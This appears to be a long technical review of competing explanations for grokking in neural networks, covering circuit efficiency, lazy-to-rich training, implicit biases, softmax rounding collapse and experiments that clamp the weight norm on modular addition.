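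Memorizing networks trained on more data needed a larger norm to produce logits of a given size. For generalizing networks, the required norm did not depend on the amount of data. Both results agree with the prediction and directly test the argument's premise. The first is not very surprising, since storing more facts should take larger weights. The second is better evidence that the generalizing networks use a rule, although Varma and colleagues had selected these networks for doing so.

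Memorizing networks had a much wider range of norms than generalizing ones, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. When all the generalizing networks are plotted together, larger norms do not seem to come with larger logits. The expected relation appears only among networks that share a seed and a dataset size but differ in weight decay.

Varma and colleagues suspect that many different circuits carry out the same algorithm and that the starting weights determine which one training finds. Some key frequencies, for example, could be more efficient than others. The difference could be large, because a network with a single frequency needs far larger weights than one with several well-chosen frequencies. If so, the critical size must also differ from seed to seed, and the figure of roughly 12% is an average over networks rather than a constant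 of the task.

Random answers may also be a poor stand-in for what a network memorizes during grokking, as Shah acknowledged. In true addition, a + b and b + a have the same answer, and Varma and colleagues mention that some networks memorize in a way that treats the two alike, which leaves fewer separate facts to store. This shortcut doesn't work with random answers, so the experiment could make real memorization look less efficient than it is.

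### Watching the norm change hands

Varma and colleagues also followed both circuits through one randomly picked grokking run. They counted the angle-adding waves in the logits as the generalizing circuit's contribution and everything else as the memorizing circuit's. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. Over the next 1,300 steps, the norm fell and the generalizing circuit's logit overtook the memorizing circuit's. Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and by step 6,000 the network generalized well. Truong and colleagues saw a similar order of events in their MLPs on modular addition, where the numbers' representations concentrated on fewer waves as the norm fell from its peak.

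The theory predicts this order. But between steps 200 and 1,500, the logits of both circuits grew while the total norm shrank, which doesn't fit the simplified model. In that model, the circuits are fixed and only their strengths change, so both could not have grown as the norm fell. The circuits themselves must have become more efficient, perhaps by losing weights that did nothing.

The measurement also has a known bias toward the generalizing circuit. Both circuits raise the right answer's score on training examples, so the method counts some of the memorizing circuit's effect as the generalizing circuit's. The generalizing circuit may therefore have overtaken the memorizing one later than step 1,500, closer to when test loss fell.

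In another experiment, they took a network that already generalized, trained it further on datasets of 390 to 1,494 sums, and compared the two circuits' logits at the end. Among networks of equal norm, the ratio of the generalizing to the memorizing logit rose steadily with the amount of data, as the model predicts for a mixture of the two circuits, but it rose by a factor of about a million. If the memorizing circuit's squared norm grows in proportion to the data, its norm should only double over this range, and the inverse-cube rule would then change the ratio by a factor of about eight. The comparison is rough, because a ratio of logits can become extreme when one of them is close to zero, but the model still greatly underestimates the increase.

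### Assumptions that critics can press

The explanation needs two clusters of circuits with none in between. If a network could move from memorizing to generalizing through a series of partly general circuits, each a little more efficient than the last, test accuracy would rise gradually. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the gap between the clusters is what makes modular arithmetic special. A language model, by contrast, needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits involved to have a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

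The two circuits are also less independent than they are in the model. Varma told Filan that it is "completely unrealistic" for the circuits to have separate weights and interact only when their logits are added. Much of a network's norm sits in the same weights before and after it generalizes, so the circuits probably compete for weights and take them from each other. He defended the model by saying that it still makes good predictions.

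Evidence from other tasks suggests that memorization and generalization are even more closely connected. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had memorized wrong answers in a reasoning task, and found that the generalizing circuit appeared to be contained in the memorizing circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning paths whether or not they have grokked, and concludes that grokking only connects memorized facts to a circuit that already exists. In such cases it makes little sense to compare the efficiency of two competing circuits. However, neither result concerns modular addition, where the generalizing circuit is much easier to distinguish from the rest of the network.

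A larger gap in the theory is that it doesn't explain why the generalizing circuit forms slowly. The delay depends on this slowness, but the simulation just assumes it by using a small starting number. The best suggestion builds on the idea of Jermyn and Shlegeris. A generalizing circuit has several parts that are useful only together. In modular addition, a network gains little from placing the numbers on circles if the later layers can't add angles. While all the parts are weak, strengthening any one of them barely lowers the loss, so they grow slowly. As they get stronger, they speed up each other's growth. Memorization is faster because a network can memorize examples one at a time, and each one lowers the loss immediately.

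This is plausible, but the parts must have some initial strength, or training would have nothing to build on. Varma thinks a random network may contain very weak versions of the right circuits by chance, but he told Filan that the question was still open. Another possible cause is that memorization removes most of the training loss, which leaves little gradient to build anything else. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), an earlier analysis attributed grokking to weak gradients of this kind, after finding that generalizing solutions are accessible and more numerous than memorizing ones.

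The theory describes the balance at the end of training, so it gives no formula for the delay, but it does suggest why the delay grows with less data. Near the critical size, the generalizing circuit is only slightly more efficient, so each shift of norm to it from the memorizing circuit reduces the total norm very little. But Varma and colleagues say they could not explain why the delay grows so steeply. In some tasks, the speed at which circuits form may even decide the outcome. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied how networks learn to use patterns in their input, and found a threshold between memorizing and generalizing that depends on which circuit forms first, which a theory of efficiency at the end of training cannot predict.

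Finally, the theory measures a circuit's efficiency only by its norm, but networks can carry only limited information between layers, and circuits that share weights can interfere with each other. Varma suggested to Filan that robustness to interference or to dropout might count as other kinds of efficiency. The theory also includes the penalty on large weights in the loss, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately. The two methods can produce different final weights, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the networks that Varma and colleagues trained.

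Varma and colleagues consider the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks can also grok without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes some whose weight norm kept growing as they grokked. Davies and colleagues used very little weight decay. At their usual setting of 0.00001, with a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only 0.4% over 400,000 steps. The difference in efficiency that Varma and colleagues measured is therefore unlikely to be what favoured the slow pattern in those networks.

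## The view that the delay comes from a change in how the network learns

Because networks can grok without weight decay, several groups have looked for the cause in the training process itself. Most argue that a network first fits its data crudely and learns useful features only later. Others attribute the delay to the optimizer, or to the rounding errors a computer makes when a network is almost certain of its answers.

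### Lazy and rich training

A network's features are the quantities it computes from an input on the way to an answer, such as the waves in modular addition. In lazy training, a network fits its data while its features barely change from their random starting state, whereas in rich training the features change to suit the task.

Large starting weights make a network lazy. Take a model that multiplies its input by a², where a is its only weight, and suppose that training has to raise a² by 1. If a starts at 100, a² has to go from 10,000 to 10,001, so a only has to move to 100.005. The output's sensitivity to a, which is 2a for an input of 1, barely changes. If a starts at 0.1, a² has to go from 0.01 to 1.01, so a has to rise to about 1 and the sensitivity grows tenfold.

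While the sensitivities stay fixed, a network's output is approximately

starting output + sum over all weights of (starting sensitivity × change in the weight)

This is a linear model whose features are the starting sensitivities, and training only sets how much each one counts. Researchers describe such a model by its neural tangent kernel, which compares the sensitivities for pairs of inputs. The model can fit complicated data, but it generalizes well only if its random features happen to suit the task.

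### Fitting a square with the wrong features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it fits its training data lazily and learns features only afterwards. Their main example uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is

y = ½ (β · x)²

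where β · x is a weighted sum of those numbers with fixed weights β that the network has to discover. The network averages N neurons, each with its own list of weights wᵢ:

f = (α/N) × sum of φ(wᵢ · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The starting features are mostly linear, because the squared term in φ is small. The target is the same for x and −x, so a linear function is useless for predicting it, but it can still fit part of a small training set. Learning the square from the starting features takes on the order of D² examples, while a network that turns its neurons towards β needs only on the order of D. Between these two amounts of data, a network can generalize if it learns features, and it generalizes late if it starts out lazy.

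The test loss in this model splits exactly into parts, so Kumar and colleagues could see why it rose and then fell. It rose at first because the network was fitting a linear function. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons began to line up with β, the linear parts cancelled out, and the test loss fell.

They name three conditions for grokking: the network's starting features suit the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and the training set is neither too small nor too large. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the delay disappeared. To test the first condition, they ranked possible sets of answers by how easily a network's starting features could fit them, and trained on one set at a time. On the easiest set, training and test loss fell together. On the 70th, the network grokked, and on the 100th it never generalized.

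### Lengthening and removing the delay

The main control parameter is α, which multiplies the network's output. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. When α is small, the features change from the start and the delay disappears. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² so that early training ran at the same speed for every value of α.

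Changing α also lengthened or removed the delay in the *Omnigrok* experiment on images of handwritten digits, and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for addition modulo 113. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, lists other ways to remove the delay by moving the network out of lazy training, such as smaller starting weights or larger target values. It describes grokking as the result of a poor starting point.

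The transformer is the least convincing case. Its training loss soon departed from that of the linear approximation, so it was not lazy for long, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the change from lazy to rich training "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism". The parameter α also multiplies the logits, which changes how quickly the loss approaches zero and may partly explain why α affected the delay in this network. Kumar and colleagues also have no formula for the length of the delay or the amount of data required.

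On this view, a large starting norm delays generalization because it makes the network lazy, and other causes of laziness should have the same effect. In a two-layer network, doubling the starting weights had roughly the same effect as quadrupling α. Kumar and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that weight decay helps because it disturbs the balance of weight changes that keeps the features fixed. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

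They accept the circuit efficiency theory's claim that there are two kinds of solution and that a network reaches the memorizing one first, but they reject its claim that the network then switches to the generalizing one because that solution needs a smaller weight norm. In the polynomial example, and in a network trained on addition modulo 23, the weight norm rose during training. Both networks used squared error, the squared difference between output and target, so larger logits were not an advantage in themselves. Efficiency therefore explains these two cases poorly, and without weight decay it is unclear what would have favoured an efficient solution. But the addition network trained on 90% of the table, under very different conditions from those in which Varma and colleagues tested their theory.

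### An early bias and a late one

In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues formalized a similar idea by proving that a network can have one implicit bias early in training and a different one later. An implicit bias is a tendency of training to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data.

The theorems apply to networks with the scaling property that Varma and colleagues used, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of c. The outputs must also change smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU. The starting weights are s times some fixed values, with a very large s, and the network's initial output is zero. Weight decay λ is small but not zero, and the learning rate is infinitely small. Under these conditions, the change comes at about

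t = ln(s)/λ

For classification, the network behaves until shortly before this time like the best linear classifier on its starting features. Shortly afterwards, it moves towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin for its norm, though the theorem does not guarantee that this point has the largest margin. The margin is the lead of the right answer on the hardest training example. When s is large enough, the change takes place between 99% and 101% of the time in the formula, and a larger s can make this range as narrow as desired. This explains why the transition is sudden, which the earlier theories mostly left unexplained.

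Weight decay determines how long the delay lasts. At first, the weights shrink as s × e^(−λt), where s is their initial scale, λ is the strength of weight decay and t is training time, while their proportions hardly change. Because the weights are so large, a tiny change in their proportions is enough to fit the data. Once this factor has fallen to about 1, tiny changes are no longer enough and the features have to change.

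This theory explains the length of the delay in nearly the same way as the weight norm theory, except that the delay ends when lazy training ends, not when the weights reach the Goldilocks shell. Lyu and colleagues object to the shell because, in the networks they study, rescaling all the weights changes the size of the outputs but not which answer is highest. A network can therefore represent the same classifier at any norm, so a small norm cannot be what makes generalization possible. The late bias toward a large margin for a given norm is also close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. For the early phase, however, Lyu and colleagues derive the delay from the starting weights instead of assuming that one circuit grows slowly.

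They confirmed the effect on two simple tasks. In one, each input had 100,000 coordinates, only three of which determined the answer, and the network trained on 256 examples. The early bias spreads weight over all the coordinates, while the late one concentrates it on a few. Test accuracy jumped to 100% long after the network had fitted its training data. In the other task, a model filled in an ordinary multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The early bias puts zeros in all the missing cells. The model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its test loss fell only after about a million.

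The late bias helps only if it suits the data. Lyu and colleagues also constructed a task that suits the early bias instead. The network reached 100% test accuracy on this task, but with longer training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking.

A late bias can also arise without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues found that a two-layer network trained without it still learned addition modulo 97, but test accuracy rose gradually as training time went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. They could reach such times only by raising the learning rate enormously as the loss fell. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the two phases similarly, as a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift towards smaller weights among solutions that fit the data.

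### Delays in models without circuits

If simple models also generalize late, grokking cannot always depend on a circuit. Noam Levi and colleagues studied a linear model that learns to copy another linear model from random inputs. They showed that a sharp rise in accuracy can come from the way researchers score the answers, as Gning and Dohmatob (2026) recount in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. In regression, an answer typically counts as correct if its error is below some threshold. Suppose the test loss is always 100 times the training loss and both halve every 1,000 steps. The test loss then crosses any threshold about 6,600 steps after the training loss, though the model has learned nothing new in between. This concern is valid for regression tasks but doesn't apply directly to modular addition, where an answer is right or wrong without any threshold.

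Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found delayed generalization in Gaussian processes, which predict an answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Training adjusts how similarity depends on distance. In one task, the answer depended on three of the 40 input coordinates and the rest were noise. The researchers also produced a delay in linear regression, but only in a very contrived case with two training examples. The model received x, x², x³ and sin(100x). Only x was useful, but its starting weight was 0.0005, while each of the others started at 0.9.

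Their explanation applies to any model that minimizes the sum of its error and a penalty for complexity. Such a model can first find a complicated solution with a low error, and the penalty then moves it to a simpler one. This explanation has the same form as the weight norm and efficiency theories, with complexity in place of norm. When they removed the penalty, both the delays and the generalization disappeared.

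They also lengthened the delay in neural networks by adding random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits, up to 40. By contrast, when Prieto and colleagues gave a network a random 14-digit binary code for each number modulo 113 instead of a separate input, memorization became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. So the delay depends on how researchers present the numbers as well as on the arithmetic.

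Gning and Dohmatob reached a different conclusion about penalties. In their model, one input coordinate is the correct label, 1 or −1, multiplied by a small signal strength δ. The other d coordinates are noise. The model predicts

f = u × v × (signal) + weighted sum of the noise

With n training examples, the noise weights quickly fit most of the labels by chance. The product uv grows slowly, because the signal is weak and because each factor's growth depends on the size of the other. If d is smaller than n, the wait is proportional to

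1 / (2δ(1 − d/n))

and the model generalizes without weight decay. The smaller the starting value of uv, the longer the wait, but only logarithmically.

In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay and can prevent generalization altogether. With 400 examples, 360 noise coordinates and a δ of 0.01, the model reaches 95% test accuracy only if weight decay is below about 0.00017. At 0.001, weight decay cancels the signal completely.

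The disagreement with Miller and colleagues comes from the number of noise coordinates relative to the number of examples. When there are more examples than noise coordinates, the noise cannot fit every label exactly, so some training loss remains, and reducing it moves the model towards the signal. When there are more noise coordinates than examples, the loss reaches zero and this movement stops. Gning and Dohmatob's model then never generalizes, even with weight decay. Linear regression with four weights and two examples also reaches zero loss, but there weight decay can remove the wrong weights. For a real network, the question is therefore whether reducing the training loss still moves it towards the rule after training accuracy reaches 100%.

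### Slingshots

Most grokking experiments use cross-entropy loss, which in theory never reaches zero because no finite logits give the right answer a probability of exactly 1. In practice, what happens to the remaining loss depends partly on the optimizer and the computer's arithmetic.

In 2022, Vimal Thilak and colleagues described a pattern they called the slingshot mechanism. When they kept training networks with Adam after memorization, training loss alternated between long stretches near zero and spikes that coincided with jumps in test accuracy. They suggested that these cycles cause grokking. But Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with plain gradient descent, which does not rescale its steps as Adam does, so slingshots cannot explain every case of grokking.

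Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trace the spikes to a rounding error. Let m be the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined. Its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The usual 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent 1 + e^(−17) and rounds it to 1. For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard software returns exactly zero. The slope it returns for the right answer's logit is also zero, so the loss no longer pushes that logit up, though it still pushes the wrong answers' logits down very slightly. This happens once m exceeds about 16.6.

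Adam turns this small error into a large step because it divides each step by a running average of recent slope sizes, which shrinks towards zero while nearly all the slopes are close to zero. Eventually, weight decay or the leftover pushes bring m back below 16.6 for some examples. Their slopes suddenly return, Adam divides them by a tiny number, and the loss spikes.

Barron and colleagues removed the spikes by rewriting the calculation so that it never adds e^(−m) to 1 before computing the slope. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, average test accuracy rose from 94% to 100%, and all five networks grokked sooner. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard calculation led to a spike that cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the corrected network reached 85%. The slingshots did harm in both cases, but Barron and colleagues think they seemed helpful in the original experiments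 because those networks rescaled their signals before the output layer. Each spike enlarged the weights, which then changed more slowly relative to their size, so the spikes acted like an accidental reduction in the learning rate.

### When rounding stops learning

Prieto and colleagues had already argued that many networks fail to grok without regularization because of the same rounding error, which they call softmax collapse. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when collapse set in. With 40% of the addition table, collapse came before any improvement. The higher the numerical precision, the later the stop came. Deliberately setting the right answer's slope to zero had much the same effect as collapse.

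The logits become so large because enlarging them keeps lowering the loss once every training answer is right, as Varma and colleagues also noted. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization and argue that it also explains the delay, since training mostly enlarges the existing solution instead of improving it. In the output layers, the similarity between the training steps and the direction that enlarges the logits reached 0.9, where 1 means identical.

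One of the two remedies tested, StableMax, replaces e^x in the softmax with x + 1 for positive logits and with 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. If the right answer has a logit of 9 and two wrong answers have logits of −9, the right answer gets a probability of 98%, well below the point where it would be rounded to 100%. With StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay on three common tasks, while their weight norm rose substantially.

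The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each step that only scales the weights up or down. If the weights are (3, 4) and the proposed step is (1, 2), ⊥Grad removes (1.32, 1.76), the part that enlarges the weights, and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of overfitting. This is good evidence that scaling contributes to the delay. But ⊥Grad also keeps the weight norm almost constant, and Liu and colleagues had already removed most of the delay by holding the norm fixed, so the result does not distinguish the two explanations.

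Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay helps because it counteracts the growth of the logits and so prevents softmax collapse, and that the smaller norm is a by-product. The same reasoning explains why some shallow networks grok without weight decay when they train on squared error, which penalizes logits that are too large. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, and softmax collapse cannot be the reason because squared error does not use the softmax.

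StableMax is also an imperfect test of the rounding explanation, because it changes both the loss function and the arithmetic. The correction by Barron and colleagues changes only the arithmetic, and their networks with weight decay still generalized late. Rounding can therefore stop a network from grokking, but it does not cause the delay. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues had already used 64-bit arithmetic, in which the error appears only when m exceeds about 36.7.

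## Whether weight norm is a cause and weight decay is needed

When networks grok with weight decay, their weight norm usually falls as they generalize. This fits three claims. The falling norm may cause generalization, if a network can't generalize until its norm is low enough. It may only accompany generalization, perhaps because a network that has learned the rule can work with smaller weights. Or the norm may determine how long generalization takes but not whether it happens. Whether networks need weight decay is a separate question, because other pressures can also favour one solution over another.

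### Grokking without weight decay

The evidence on weight decay looks contradictory. Power and colleagues used none in their famous division run, and in their comparison on permutations of five objects, some networks without it also generalized when trained on a large share of the table. But Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on addition modulo 113 without weight decay or some other regularization. In their run without regularization, excluded loss never rose, so the network apparently had not begun to build the generalizing circuit. Dropout worked in place of weight decay, with all three of their networks grokking at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

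The two groups used different tasks, networks, amounts of data and training times, which may explain why their results differ. Weight decay is not necessary in general, but some networks trained without any regularization had not generalized by the time researchers stopped training them. Softmax collapse may account for some of these failures.

Varma and colleagues, whose theory depends on weight decay, concede that their explanation is incomplete but don't think it is wrong. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a regularizing effect that also favours the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the switch to that circuit depends on the sum of this effect and weight decay. Suppose gradient descent has the same effect as a weight decay of 0.01. The sum is then 1.01 at a weight decay of 1, 0.11 at 0.1, and 0.01 with no weight decay. If the delay is inversely proportional to the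 sum, it is about nine times as long at a weight decay of 0.1 as at 1. With no weight decay, grokking can still happen, but the delay is about a hundred times as long as at 1.

The idea that gradient descent itself regularizes the network has some theoretical support, because training on classification tasks tends towards a large margin for a given norm even without weight decay. But Varma and colleagues did not measure this effect, so their reply fits almost any result. They can credit the effect when a network groks without weight decay and say it was too slow when a network doesn't. Runs with a series of very weak weight decay values would test the idea, because the delay should level off as weight decay shrinks instead of growing in inverse proportion to it. Their reply also doesn't apply to the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained on squared error, where larger logits are not an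 advantage in themselves.

### Penalties on something other than the norm

Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tested the L1 penalty and the nuclear norm penalty. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes many of them to zero. The nuclear norm penalty adds up how strongly a weight matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and it pushes the matrix to use only a few of them. An MLP trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with either penalty, and it took longer to generalize when the penalty was weaker or the learning rate was lower. Under the L1 penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even though the network generalized.

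A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the true weights are 0 and 1, and the only training example requires

a₁ + 2a₂ = 2

The solution with the smallest weight norm, (0.4, 0.8), is wrong. Its norm is 0.89, compared with 1 for the true weights, so weight decay favours the wrong solution. The L1 penalty favours the true weights, because their absolute values sum to 1, compared with 1.2 for the wrong solution. The model's weight norm therefore has to rise as it moves from the wrong solution to the right one.

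Notsawo and colleagues tested a larger version with 30 measurements and 100 unknown coefficients, only five of them nonzero. With a weak L1 penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the true coefficients much later. They proved that weight decay generally cannot recover the true coefficients when there are fewer measurements than unknowns. When the starting weights were large, weight decay still produced an abrupt drop in test error, but the model reached a wrong solution. They call this "grokking without understanding".

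Under an L1 penalty, once the model fits the data, each step moves a wrong coefficient towards zero by about ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β is the strength of the penalty. In this experiment η was 0.1 and β was 0.00001, so each step moved the coefficient by about 0.000001, and removing an error of 0.1 would take about 100,000 steps. As with weight decay, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty, but it grows with the size of the error instead of its logarithm. Notsawo and colleagues prove the inverse proportionality for a broad class of penalties, as long as the penalty is weak.

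Nanda and colleagues had also tried L1 penalties, with strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and their networks never grokked. They suspected that L1 concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas adding angles requires many. The results modulo 97 make this explanation unlikely to hold in general. The penalties may instead have been too strong, since a strong penalty can stop a model from fitting its data or leave it at a poor solution.

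Notsawo and colleagues also provide some support for the idea that gradient descent regularizes. They rewrote each coefficient as a product of several numbers, a simple way to add depth to a linear model. Gradient descent then found the sparse solution from small starting values without any penalty. Weak weight decay also led to grokking when there were more than two factors and the starting values were large, which it could not do in the shallow model.

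This is because weight decay now acts on the factors. For three factors whose product is a, the smallest possible sum of squares is 3|a|^(2/3). This minimum is 3 for one coefficient of 1 and totals 3.78 for two coefficients of 0.5, so weight decay favours the sparse solution. In the shallow model the corresponding sums are 1 and 0.5, so it favours spreading the weight out. The kind of solution weight decay favours therefore depends on the architecture. But a result about sparse solutions in linear models does not show that gradient descent favours efficient circuits in a transformer.

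### Holding the norm in place

Researchers have to control the norm directly to find out what it does under ordinary weight decay. Truong and colleagues did this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026). They had found that freely trained MLPs on a given task generalize at nearly the same norm, which varied by only 1–2% across training set sizes. If networks have to reach that norm to generalize, a network held above it should never generalize.

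Their main test used a two-layer MLP without normalization, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1. Freely trained networks reached 90% test accuracy at a norm of about 54.6. Truong and colleagues then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and training data. After memorization, but before generalization, they began to multiply all the weights by a common factor after every step, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They used four norms, four learning rates and 16 sets of starting weights, with a limit of 30,000 steps. The table shows the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy at each learning rate:

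| Held norm | Multiple of natural norm | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized at every one of these norms, so no particular norm was required. But the norm strongly affected how long generalization took. At a learning rate of 0.001, raising the held norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its natural value made the wait about 19 times as long. No network at the highest norm had generalized by step 20,000 at that learning rate, and the group had earlier concluded from runs of that length that a high norm prevents grokking. At each of the four learning rates, at least 12 of the 16 networks at the highest norm had generalized by step 30,000.

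Between 0.85 and 1.15 times the natural norm, the results fit an exponential law:

time to generalize ∝ e^(αρ)

Here ρ is the held norm divided by the natural norm. Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with five moduli and could use four of them for the fit. A single exponent α of about 7.5 fitted all four, so raising the held norm by a tenth of the natural norm roughly doubles the wait. Fitting each modulus separately gave exponents that fell steadily from 7.9 at modulus 41 to 7.1 at modulus 71. The group considers this drift within the noise, but four moduli are too few to establish that α is constant.

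The law also holds only within a range of norms. At 1.30 times the natural norm, the wait was 71% of the predicted time for modulus 59 and only 39% for modulus 41. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times the natural norm did not generalize within the time limit, so a norm can also be too low, at least in small tasks.

### Checks on the clamping experiment

The effect requires holding the norm in place. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the natural norm, and let training continue, the norm drifted back and the time to generalize stayed within about 15% of normal. Networks rescaled at every step to stay at their natural norm generalized at about the usual time, so the rescaling itself did not cause the delay.

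Holding the norm low had about the same effect as stronger weight decay, so the faster generalization at low norms might be ordinary regularization. Truong and colleagues argue that the delays at high norms are different, because no weight decay setting leads to generalization at norms of 63–71. But in their own results, freely trained networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, which contradicts this claim at the low end of the range. Their comparison used only runs with weight decays of 1 to 8, so they cannot tell how much of the delay weaker weight decay would also produce.

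The comparison with the learning rate also needs care, because the clamp removes the learning rate's main effect in normal training, which is to speed up the fall in norm. Truong and colleagues describe the norm as the dominant control, with a 19-fold effect against about twofold for the learning rate. In the table, an eightfold increase in learning rate shortens the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. In free training, the learning rate had as much as a sevenfold effect.

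The network's design matters too. Layer normalization rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it has little effect on the output. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalization, the total weight norm at generalization varied by 15–17% across training set sizes, while the output layer's norm varied by only 3–5%. Clamping any one group of weights, including the output layer, increased the delay by a factor of about two at most.

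Without layer normalization, the same kind of model followed an exponential law with an exponent of about 15, twice that of the MLP. The median delay rose about 100-fold, from 718 steps at 0.85 times the natural norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times. The norm therefore seems to control the delay only when it also controls the size of the network's outputs.

Truong and colleagues then tried sparse parity, which does not involve waves. As in modular addition, the norm at generalization depended on weight decay and barely on the learning rate, but here it also changed with the amount of data. Clamping the norm high had the same effect as weakening weight decay, so there was no separate delay at high norms. They suggest that sparse parity has good solutions at many norms, while modular addition has essentially one kind of solution at a particular scale. However, the comparison for modular addition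 did not include weak weight decay, so the two tasks may differ less than they appear to.

### Norm or relative step size

A network's weight norm also affects how much each training step changes the network. Adam's steps have roughly the same length however large the weights are. A step of length 0.5 at right angles to the weights (3, 4) turns them by about 5.7 degrees, but it turns (30, 40) by only 0.57 degrees. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue that step size relative to the norm, which they call the effective learning rate, is responsible for grokking, not the norm itself. For Adam, the effective learning rate is the learning rate divided by the weight norm, and for plain gradient descent, it is the learning rate divided by the squared norm. The idea is exact only for networks whose outputs stay the same when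 all the weights are multiplied by a common factor.

They trained one-layer transformers without layer normalization on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, for a million steps, with various learning rates and weight decays. In half of the experiment, they periodically rescaled the weights to their initial norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, while networks trained without rescaling did so only with strong weight decay. Among the networks trained without rescaling, the learning rate had a stronger effect than weight decay.

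Holding the weights at their initial norm prevents both the growth of the norm and the shrinking of the relative steps, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. The clamping experiment can, because Truong and colleagues varied the norm and the learning rate independently. Making the norm 1.53 times as large lengthened the wait 19-fold, while an eightfold change in learning rate changed it by at most a factor of 3.2. If only the ratio of learning rate to norm mattered, the larger norm would have been equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 1.53, which should have made little difference.

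The size of the outputs is a likely reason. With three weight matrices, a norm 1.53 times as large makes the logits roughly 3.6 times as large. Kumar and colleagues had already lengthened the delay by multiplying a network's outputs directly.

The effective learning rate explanation has stronger support in networks with layer normalization, but even there the effective learning rate is not sufficient for generalization. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization and kept rescaling the weights, the networks failed to generalize at all. Layer normalization had made the inputs to attention so large that each head put nearly all its attention on one symbol, which is hard to train away. Networks trained without rescaling can correct this by shrinking the weights that cause it, but rescaling prevents that. The rescaled networks generalized once the researchers applied weight decay to the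 scale parameters inside the layer normalization.

With this set-up, Lyle and colleagues could trigger grokking by raising the learning rate. They first trained networks at a rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 then changed the features and led to generalization, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. Rescaling kept the norm of the weight matrices fixed, so a fall in that norm cannot have caused the generalization. The networks still needed decay on the scale parameters, however, so some pressure towards smaller values remained.

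### Same norm, different structure

The total norm also doesn't measure how weight is distributed across a network. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained an MLP on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, then removed the smallest 60% of its weights. They reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the sparse network. It generalized almost as soon as it had fitted its training data.

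Removing weights also lowers the starting norm, so Minegishi and colleagues compared the sparse network with two full networks whose starting weights they had scaled down, one to match its ordinary weight norm and the other to match its sum of absolute weights. The sparse network generalized much sooner than either. Sparsity alone did not explain this, because networks pruned to the same sparsity before training by four other methods did worse than the full network.

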